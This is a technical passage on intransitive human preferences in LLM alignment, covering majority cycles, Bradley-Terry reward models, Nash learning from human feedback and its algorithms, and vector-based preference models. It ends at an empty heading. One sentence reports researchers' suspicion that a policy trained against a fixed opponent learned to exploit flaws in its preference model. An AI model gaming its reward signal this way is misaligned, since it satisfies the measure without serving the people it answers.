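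The evidence is consistent with a few people having stable cyclic preferences, perhaps one of the 18 students in the replication. Researchers picked the gambles in these experiments for their potential to produce cycles, so the results are a poor guide to how often annotators have cyclic preferences among ordinary chatbot responses.

### Cycles from several criteria

People's preferences may be more likely to form cycles when options differ in several ways. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

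| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and money, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and money. Anyone who picks the partner who is better on more criteria will prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, as 17 of the 62 students did.

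The students' majority preferences also formed a cycle. They preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. These majorities total 129 votes, but 62 students with consistent rankings could have cast at most 124 of them, because each could agree with the majority on at most two of the three pairs. Since each student judged each pair only once, some of the 17 individual cycles may have been slips.

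The partners rank x, y, z on the first criterion, y, z, x on the second, and z, x, y on the third. These are the same rankings the three annotators gave in the Condorcet cycle described earlier. Two of the three criteria support each preference, just as two of the three annotators did. An annotator who compares chatbot responses by the number of criteria won could have the same kind of cycle if one response is the most accurate, another the friendliest and a third the shortest.

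### How likely a majority cycle is

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often majority preferences form a cycle when every annotator has a consistent ranking. They divided annotators in random proportions among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

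For larger numbers of responses they use a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight $\lambda$. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and continues. The probability of the ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}\cdots\frac{\lambda_{n-1}}{\lambda_{n-1}+\lambda_n}.$$

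With weights of 7.4, 2.7 and 1 for A, B and C, an annotator puts A first 67% of the time and then B above C 73% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. Annotators draw their rankings independently. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three annotators and weights that stay within fixed limits,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that don't depend on the number of responses $n$. The probability of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses multiply.

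In the simple case of three annotators and equal weights, any particular three responses form a majority cycle with probability 1/18. A set of 99 responses can be split into 33 separate triples. The chance that none of these is a cycle is $(17/18)^{33}$, or 15%, so the chance of a cycle somewhere in the set is at least 85%. With 300 responses, the chance is over 99%.

That near-certainty comes from the number of triples. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, and a single cyclic one is enough for the theorem. The probability that any particular triple is cyclic is still one in 18, however many responses there are. For training, the share of comparisons that belong to cycles matters more than whether any cycle exists.

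The result also depends on annotators disagreeing a lot. Equal weights mean that everyone's ranking is completely random, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman showed in 2003 that majority cycles in large groups are most likely under this assumption, unless the population's own majorities are cyclic. With the weights of 7.4, 2.7 and 1, the chance that three annotators' majority preferences form a cycle falls from 5.6% to 1.1%.

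Because the weights must stay within fixed limits, a larger set of responses contains more that are nearly equal in quality. This describes a hundred samples from the same language model answering an open-ended question reasonably well, but it fits less well when some responses are clearly correct and others clearly wrong.

Suppose instead that each annotator has a 90% chance of holding one particular ranking, however many responses there are. With three annotators, at least two hold it 97.2% of the time, and the majorities then follow that ranking. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most 2.8%, even with a million responses. This case can't arise under the Luce model with its limits on the weights, because the probability of any one complete ranking shrinks towards zero as responses are added.

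Independence is also doubtful when annotators work from the same guidelines. Shared guidelines should usually make annotators agree more, which leads to fewer cycles. But if the guidelines leave a question open, annotators might divide into three camps like those in the Condorcet example. A population divided this way has a real majority cycle, which more data will not remove. Kurrild-Klitgaard, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found a majority cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

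The Luce model itself doesn't describe a population of this kind. The probability that an annotator ranks response $i$ above response $j$ works out to

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\log\lambda_i$. A reward model can represent the population's preferences exactly, and those preferences contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the number of annotators grows, which is compatible with the theorem because its constants depend on that number.

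Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences accurately. Under their own assumptions, this conclusion holds for the majority preferences of a small panel but not for the population the panel comes from. Developers who pool labels across many annotators and similar prompts are mostly trying to learn the population's preferences.

### What feedback datasets can show

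A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can't show a cycle among the responses to a prompt, even if all its annotators have cyclic preferences. At most, it could show a cycle among types of response. If its responses have labels such as short, detailed or friendly, we can pool many prompts and compare how often each type beats each of the others.

Even where a dataset has all three pairs for a prompt, one label per pair wouldn't distinguish a cycle from noise. To tell a 60% preference from an even split, we need roughly 100 judgments of that pair, which give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Testing all three pairs for one possible cycle would take 300 judgments, which would cost at least $300 at a dollar or more each.

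Even a very large dataset may be unable to show cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of the comparisons come from SHP-2, an earlier dataset drawn from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. If A beats B and B beats C under this rule, then A is newer than C and has a higher score, so these labels can't form a cycle, whatever the voters would have said in direct comparisons.

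Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity in LLM judges, which are language models used to pick the better of two responses, but reported no corresponding figure for people.

| LLM judge | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

The rates are hard to interpret without knowing which triples they cover. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. They don't report how many triples they tested or whether the rates leave out the untestable ones. A judge that decided each comparison by coin flip would form cycles in 25% of all triples but in 50% of the testable ones.

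Some of these cycles may come from the order in which the judge saw the answers. In the researchers' example, the judge compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A. A judge that always favoured the first answer would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o, so the two judges with more cycles were also more sensitive to order. With only three models, this is only weak evidence that order contributes to the cycles.

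### How one team handles cycles

Developers can also try to deal with inconsistent labels before training a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe doing this with a collection of 40 million comparisons, of which they selected 26 million. They accept that human preferences are often intransitive and use a Bradley-Terry model as an approximation. They expect cycles mainly where responses are nearly tied, where a subjective question has several good answers, or where groups of annotators disagree.

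Near-ties are a plausible source of cycles. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) report many ties in common preference datasets. In one example, GPT-4 gave 8.5 to both of two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois, but the dataset still marked one as preferred. Annotators who have to pick a winner in such pairs choose at random, so their labels will often form cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same criticism of psychology experiments that don't let people say they are indifferent.

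Ordinary disagreement can account for a lot of cycles too. Liu and colleagues at Skywork had people label pairs again without help from language models, and compared the results with human-verified labels. The two agreed on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. Suppose there is a true ranking of three responses and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The labels form a cycle if only the comparison of the best with the worst is wrong, or if only the other two are. The probability of this is

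$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

With error rates of 19% and 24% per comparison, errors alone would produce cycles in 15% and 18% of sets of three responses. The true figures would probably be lower, because people make fewer mistakes when comparing the best response with the worst. Still, noise alone could produce cycle rates like the 11% in the money gambles. Some researchers think cycles in judgments of text come mostly from this kind of noise.

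The Skywork team handles such inconsistencies in three ways. First, language models tag each pair by how objective and how controversial it is. About three-quarters of the pairs are objective, and a similar share have low controversy, so the team expects most cycles to occur among the rest. Second, they repeatedly train a reward model, find the human-verified pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about, and collect labels for similar pairs. Third, they train a second, "gold" reward model only on human-verified labels and use it to filter the large pool of remaining pairs. They keep a pair if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the earlier reward model or a group of LLM judges.

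As evidence that this works, the team reports that people agreed with 86% of the filter's decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. These figures suggest that the filter removes many mistakes, but the team doesn't report how many cycles there were. The gold model gives each response a single score, so it must disagree with at least one label in any cycle, whether the cycle is real or the result of mistakes. The pairs that pass the filter therefore can't contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt, even if every annotator's preferences formed one.

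## Nash learning, which trains without a single score

Developers can train a network to read two responses together, rather than score each separately, and predict how likely people are to prefer the first. Such a preference model can represent any set of preference rates, including rates that form a cycle. With a reward model, the language model can be trained toward the highest-scoring response, or any of those tied for it. But in a cycle every response loses to another, so training needs a new target.

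In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train the language model toward a Nash policy, an idea from game theory. No other policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen annotator picks the better response. A player's payoff is the probability of winning,

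$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y'),$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. A response wins half the time against itself. The two payoffs always add up to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose one player announces a policy and the opponent then chooses the best reply. The opponent knows the policy's probabilities but not which response will come up. Let $v$ be the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. It can't be more than 1/2, because the opponent can copy the announced policy and tie. The rules are the same for both players, so whoever moves second can expect $1-v$. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, moving first is no disadvantage in a game like this, with finitely many responses. So $v=1-v$, which means that $v=1/2$ and some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

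This argument doesn't require transitive preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, where the preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy plays each move with probability one third.

Social choice theorists already knew this solution, which *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). In an election, it is a lottery over candidates, with probabilities chosen so that no candidate would get more than half the votes, on average, against a winner drawn from it. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, which explains the title of the *Jackpot!* paper. Dudík and colleagues (2015) called the same solution a von Neumann winner.

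### The Nash policy in the worked example

In the earlier worked example, annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of the three responses under the Nash policy. A's win rate is 40 points above 50% against B and 10 points below 50% against C, so A ties with the policy if $0.4b=0.1c$. C's win rate is 10 points above 50% against A and 10 points below 50% against B, so C ties if $a=b$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, A and B each get 1/6 and C gets 2/3.

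| Response | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Against the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Every response ties with the mixture, so every policy does too. The Bradley-Terry policy, which answered A about 98% of the time, loses to a policy that always answers C.

C gets the largest share even though A has the highest average win rate. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's share is large because A beats B by a wide margin, which makes B, the only response that beats C, a risky choice.

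The Nash policy does worse than the Bradley-Terry policy against some opponents. If the opponent picks one of the three responses at random, the Bradley-Terry policy wins about 60% of the time and the Nash policy only ties. The two policies also tie against each other. The Nash policy gives up wins against weak opponents in return for never losing on average.

Nash learning does avoid some of the problems caused by the choice of pairs. When annotators compared A with C four times as often as the other pairs, the Bradley-Terry ranking changed. The Nash policy would stay the same, because 60% of people would still prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues argue that an ideal preference model learns the rate for each pair, however often that pair occurs. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs. Near-copies don't help a response either. Five identical versions of C would split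 its 2/3 probability, and A and B would keep 1/6 each.

Small changes to win rates in a cycle also have smaller effects than under the Bradley-Terry fit. When A's win rate against B rises from 67% to 70% in the balanced cycle, A's share under the Nash policy goes from 33% to 31%, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit took it to 49%. Munos and colleagues consider this gradual change an advantage when groups want different things. But it is strange that A becomes less common when it wins more often. And without a cycle, the Nash policy can change abruptly. If there are only two responses and support for the first falls from 51% to 49%, the policy switches from always giving the first to always giving the second.

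### When the Nash policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, a Nash policy always gives the same response if and only if that response beats all the others. If one response beats all the others, any policy that sometimes gives something else loses to it, so it can't be a Nash policy. Conversely, if a Nash policy always gives the same response, no other response beats that one, and since there are no ties, it beats them all.

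A cycle therefore doesn't always produce a mixture. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

More generally, they show that the responses divide into tiers. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a cycle. The Nash policy uses only the top tier. In the earlier example of the gourmets, it would mix caviar, foie gras and truffles and leave out the hamburger. If the policy mixes, it uses at least three responses, but it may leave out part of the top tier. Liu and colleagues give a four-response cycle in which three responses each have a probability of one third and the fourth has zero, even though it beats one of them.

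They also calculate how often one response beats all the others when a panel of $m$ annotators ranks $n$ responses under the Luce model. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks like

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}.$$

For three annotators this is $1/\sqrt n$, and for a large odd panel it is close to $1/n$. They conclude that Nash learning will very probably keep a variety of responses and so preserve minority preferences. Like their result on cycles, this conclusion holds for a small panel but not for the Bradley-Terry population from which the panel is drawn. In that population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so the Nash policy gives only that response. Liu and colleagues show that RLHF without a penalty gives the same response in that case.

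Nash learning can produce a different policy from RLHF even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the colour example, the Nash policy always answers blue, the majority's choice, while the Bradley-Terry policy nearly always answers red.

The two can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, if only some policies are available. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a policy can give the best response only if it gives the worst one twice as often. This mix has an average score of 0.73, which beats the 0.69 from always giving the middle response. But people would prefer the middle response in 50.5% of comparisons. The average score depends on how much better a response is, unlike the win rate, which depends only on how often people prefer it.

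### The penalty and the implicit reward

Like RLHF, Nash learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. Each player's payoff becomes the win rate minus $\beta$ times the player's own KL divergence (plus the opponent's, which the player can't influence). Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash policy. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*)/\beta}.$$

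This is the RLHF formula with the score replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, we have to search for a policy that satisfies the equation. With equal reference probabilities, the worked example gives the following results.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Nash, β = 0.01 | 19% | 15% | 66% |
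| Nash, β = 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Bradley-Terry, β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.02% | 1.5% |

Both rows use β = 0.1, but this value keeps the policy closer to the reference in Nash learning, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 while scores are unbounded.

The formula also means that a policy trained with Nash learning has an implicit reward for each response, so its ranking of responses can't be cyclic. With β = 0.1, the order is C, A, B. The preference model represents the cycle, but the trained language model is a single probability distribution, as in RLHF. However, RLHF fixes the scores before it trains the policy, while in Nash learning they change with the policy.

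### How Nash-MD finds the policy

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a variant of a standard optimization method called mirror descent. Each round has three steps:

1. It forms an opponent by blending the current policy $\pi_t$ with the reference policy. The blend is a geometric mixture, $\bar\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
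2. It works out each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. It multiplies the opponent's probabilities by $e^{\eta P(y\,\succ\,\bar\pi_t)}$ and rescales them to get the next policy.

In the worked example, suppose the current and reference policies both give each response a third of the time. A, B and C then win 60%, 40% and 50% of the time against the opponent. With $\eta=1$, the next policy gives A 36.7%, B 30.1% and C 33.2%. A gains most at first, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. But as A becomes more common and B rarer, A's win rate falls and C's rises, so later rounds favour C.

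A simpler algorithm could keep cycling among A, B and C, because C does well when A is common, B does well when C is common, and A does well when B is common. For many such algorithms, the average of all the policies so far approaches the Nash policy, but the latest policy may not. Using the average would mean storing every past version of the language model and picking one at random for each response.

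With Nash-MD, the latest policy converges. The proof shows that each round shrinks the divergence from the Nash policy by a fraction $\eta\beta$ and adds at most $2\eta^2$. If the step size decreases at the right speed, then after $T$ rounds

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can update a table with the exact probability of every response. Even then, its guarantee is weak at realistic settings. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps in their experiments, which gives a bound of 12.5 on the divergence. With a divergence that large, the trained model could give the Nash policy's typical responses over 100,000 times less often than the Nash policy does.

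For a language model, they replace the exact update with small gradient steps. The current model writes one response and the opponent writes another. The training step then raises or lowers the probability of the first response according to

$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Nobody can sample directly from a geometric mixture over whole responses, so "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time, which isn't quite the same distribution. It also keeps the reference policy's weight in the opponent fixed, although the theory calls for reducing it.

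### Simpler and faster methods

Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimization (SPO, 2024) does not use the blended opponent. As Rosset and colleagues describe it, each response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, and the next policy gives more probability to responses with higher rewards. SPO requires training only one model, but the convergence proof covers the average of all the policies, not the latest one. Wu and colleagues' SPPO, which has the same full name, also updates the policy using win rates estimated from samples.

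Online IPO is even simpler. IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, normally trains on a fixed dataset. Its optimum has the same form as the Nash formula, except that the win rates are against the responses in the dataset. In the online version, the current model generates both responses in each pair, so the win rates are against the model itself. A model that has reached the optimum for its own responses therefore satisfies the Nash formula exactly. Munos and colleagues note that this amounts to self-play, the special case of Nash-MD in which the reference policy has no weight in the opponent.

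Rosset and colleagues designed direct Nash optimization (DNO) to make Nash learning as easy to run as DPO. It works in a few large batches. In the practical version, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 compares them with each other and with responses GPT-4 wrote itself. The researchers keep only the pairs with a clear winner, train the model on them with a loss similar to DPO's, and repeat. They prove that an idealized version converges to the Nash policy on average.

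Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) address the circling with *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. In each round, EGPO makes a trial update, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using the win rates against the trial policy. If A is becoming more common, the real update already takes this into account, which dampens the circling. The distance to the penalized Nash policy then shrinks by a constant factor each round. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the unpenalized Nash policy, EGPO needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for SPO and SPPO. Noisy estimates of the win rates don't slow EGPO down, but they limit how close it can get.

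Zhou and colleagues also note that many earlier methods define the next policy as the solution of an optimization problem. In practice, developers can only approximate that solution with a few gradient steps, and the errors build up over the rounds. EGPO can instead be written as single gradient steps on a version of the online IPO loss.

Another difficulty is that a method that samples only from its current model may never try a good response that the model rarely writes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of samples needed by INPO, a popular iterative method by Zhang and colleagues, can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The paper adds a second policy to find responses about which the comparisons so far provide little information, and a loss term that keeps each new policy close to the last. In theory, these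 changes remove the exponential growth. For language models, the paper uses an approximation called DENPO that takes less compute.

### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of equal size on 92,820 human comparisons. On new comparisons, the preference model matched people's choices about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. They then used each to train smaller language models. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for every two models compared. The table shows how often the models trained on the preference model beat the one trained with RLHF.

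| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is at most 2.3 points. The best version clearly beat RLHF, but the results fall, rise and fall again between weights of 0.125 and 0.5, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also matter. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that Nash learning is superior. The two approaches used different models of the comparisons, and the penalties selected for them also differed (0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for Nash learning).

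DNO produced a larger improvement. Rosset and colleagues used it to train Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its responses with GPT-4-Turbo's. Corrected for response length, its win rate rose from 7% to 33%, the best result for a model of that size at the time, and it beat a model ten times larger. However, GPT-4 judged the training responses and wrote some of them, so the model may partly have learned to write like its opponent.

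Nan and colleagues compared three methods, XPO, INPO and DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. XPO is a version of DPO that collects new samples and assumes a Bradley-Terry model, while INPO and DENPO are Nash methods. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, GPT-4o-mini compared the responses with those of an early GPT-4.

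| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, same step size as INPO | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO did no better than INPO at the same step size, but it tolerates larger steps. With steps eight times larger, INPO fell to 26.8% on AlpacaEval 2, below the model it started from.

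### Whether the gains come from allowing cycles

Researchers usually motivate Nash learning by pointing out that reward models can't represent preference cycles, but the experiments don't support crediting its better results to avoiding this limitation.

The feedback in Nan and colleagues' experiment came from a Skywork reward model, so it could contain cycles only through noise. The ability to handle cycles therefore doesn't explain why INPO and DENPO did better than XPO. The methods also differ in how they choose responses to compare and how they update the model, and either difference could explain the gap.

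Munos and colleagues' results show little sign of cycles either. PaLM 2 compared 14 models, and one of them, Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125, beat every other. The only cycles are among four nearly tied models, with win rates of at most 51.2%, well within the margin of error. Responses to individual prompts could still form cycles that cancel out when we average over prompts. The choice of training opponent mattered much more. With the same preference model, training against the current policy nearly matched RLHF, while training against a fixed opponent lost badly to RLHF. The researchers suspect that the model trained against the fixed opponent learned to exploit flaws in the preference model.

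DNO's rise from 7% to 33% is the difference between the starting model and the final one, so it combines the effects of new samples, repeated rounds, GPT-4's judgments and GPT-4's responses in training.

New samples and cycles are also hard to separate for a theoretical reason. As the earlier section explained, when both responses in each comparison come from one policy, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their win rate against that policy. If developers collect new comparisons from the current model in every round and refit the reward model, its scores put the responses in the same order as SPO's rewards. In the worked example, once the policy gives A 98% of the time, C has the highest win rate against it, so the next reward model puts C first. A series of reward models can therefore follow the cycle, even though no single one can represent it.

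A comparison of Nash learning with ordinary one-round RLHF therefore provides little evidence about the value of a preference model. A better test would give both methods the same annotators and the same number of new samples per round, and would refit the reward model after every round. It would also need prompts on which people's preferences are known to be strongly cyclic.

### Objections to the Nash policy

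The most obvious objection to a mixed policy is that it gives different answers to people who ask the same thing. In the worked example, one user in six gets B, although 90% of annotators prefer A to B. The guarantee of winning at least half the time holds on average over many responses, so it does little for someone who asked once and got B. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal. It may be welcome when someone asks for a poem, but it would be worse for medical advice. Still, the Nash policy mixes only when no response beats all the others, which should be uncommon for questions with a clearly correct answer.

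When one response does beat all the others, the Nash policy always gives that response. If 51% of users prefer it and 49% prefer another, nearly half the users never see what they want. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies systems that show each user several responses to choose from. It proves that, for some populations, the Nash policy can't guarantee a win rate more than slightly above 50%, however many samples it provides, because all the samples are the same. A policy that gave each of the two responses half the time would do much better. With two samples from that policy, at most 13% of users would prefer any single alternative to both.

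Cai and Zheng propose a different game for this purpose, in which each policy competes against the combined responses of $k$ others. If every player uses the same equilibrium policy, $k$ samples from it win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single response. The guarantee is 67% for two samples and 91% for ten, and no method can guarantee more in general. For one sample it is 50%, which Nash learning also guarantees, so the Nash policy is the right choice for a system that shows only one response.

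One might instead want a model to match people's preferences, giving a response 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer it. The Nash policy can't do this even with two responses, because the one more people prefer is the better choice against any opponent, so the policy always gives it. Shi and colleagues proved in 2025 that replacing the win rate with a smooth function of it doesn't solve the problem in general.

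They also studied Smith consistency, the requirement that a policy only use responses from the top tier. Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees this when the preference rates are exact. A learned preference model makes errors, and if it estimates a 51% majority as 49%, a response from a lower tier can enter the mixture. But if every estimated rate is within two percentage points of the true one, the resulting policy still wins at least 48% of the time against any opponent.

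In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) credit Nash learning with optimal guarantees for people's welfare. These guarantees concern how well a policy can serve people when the developer knows only which of two responses they prefer. Such comparisons count a slight preference the same as a strong one, so any method that relies on them can favour a majority with a weak preference over a minority that cares much more.

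## Preference models that can represent cycles

The preference model in Nash learning can be a comparator, which reads both responses together. Two newer designs can also represent cycles but read each response separately, so they need much less compute to run on many responses.

### Comparators

To build a comparator, developers put the prompt and both responses into one text and train a language model to predict which response is preferred. To compare summaries, Munos and colleagues instructed the model in this text to answer 1 or 2, and used its output for one chosen token as the log-odds of the preference.

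Seeing both responses can make mistakes easier to spot. *GenSelect* (2025), a paper on picking the best of several answers, cites evidence that language models are better at finding errors in mathematics when they compare solutions.

The drawback of comparing responses in pairs is that $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 120 pairs for 16 responses and 4,950 for 100. A knockout tournament needs only $K-1$ comparisons, although the rounds have to run one after another. But if the preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on how the responses are paired. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever response sits out the first round wins the final.

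Comparators are also sensitive to the order of the two responses. Developers usually shuffle the order during training, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results solves this but doubles the computation. Without this averaging, a bias towards the first response can create false cycles, as may have happened with some of the LLM judges described earlier.

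### One vector per response

Zhang and colleagues' own design is the General Preference Model (GPM). A network reads each response separately, as in a reward model, but outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers, $(x_i,y_i)$, and the log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ are

$$s_{ij}=x_iy_j-y_ix_j.$$

This product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses only flips its sign. The chances of A beating B and of B beating A therefore add up to 100%.

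To get a cycle, we can place three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other.

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For A over B, the product is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which corresponds to a 70% preference. The products for B over C and for C over A are also 0.87, so each response beats the next one in the cycle 70% of the time.

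The product equals the two vectors' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first to the second, so a response beats every other response whose vector lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Vectors spread around the whole circle can therefore form a cycle, but vectors that all lie within one half of the circle are ordered by angle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number in each vector is 1. The product is then $x_i-x_j$, and the vectors all point above the horizontal axis, so they can't form a cycle.

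The vectors can also have different lengths. For example, A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 2.20) and C = (0, −0.41) reproduce the rates of 90%, 60% and 60% from the earlier example. Two numbers per vector are enough for any three responses. Larger sets may need vectors with more numbers, which the GPM splits into pairs before adding up the products. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an even number of responses, vectors with as many numbers as there are responses can reproduce any table of preference rates. In practice they use two to eight numbers. The network also gives each pair a weight that depends on the prompt, so a consideration can count more for some prompts than for others.

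The network does nearly all the computing when it reads the responses, and the products cost almost nothing.

| Design | Network runs for K responses | Runs for 16 responses | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | K | 16 | no |
| Comparator, one order | K(K−1)/2 | 120 | yes |
| Comparator, both orders | K(K−1) | 240 | yes |
| GPM | K | 16 | yes |

Another option is to mix several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) represents language models' choices with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which are each transitive but can produce a cycle when combined. No such mixture could reproduce the worked example, though, because its rates add up to more than the 200% limit.

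### A test on constructed cycles

To test the GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of 216 to 363 items from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They then trained a GPM and a Bradley-Terry reward model, both based on the small language model Gemma-2B-it.

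| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Any set of scores gets at least one of the three pairs in a cycle wrong, so the maximum accuracy is 67%. The reward model came close to this on three of the datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare it to random guessing.

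Zhang and colleagues measured the GPM's perfect accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs, after 50 passes through a few hundred items. This shows that the GPM can store cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts. The researchers also created the cycles themselves, by applying a rule for switching criteria to a language model's ratings, rather than collecting them from people.

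Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles can arise without switching, and they give two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, three responses (A, B and C) describe an arts center in Mississippi. They suggest that A beats B because it is more accurate, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because C describes a different institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. They report no votes, and the ratings don't support a cycle. C has the highest average rating (4.25, against 3.5 for A and 3.25 for B) and is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria. In the other example, they say A beats B, but B is rated higher on three criteria.

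### Adding a score back

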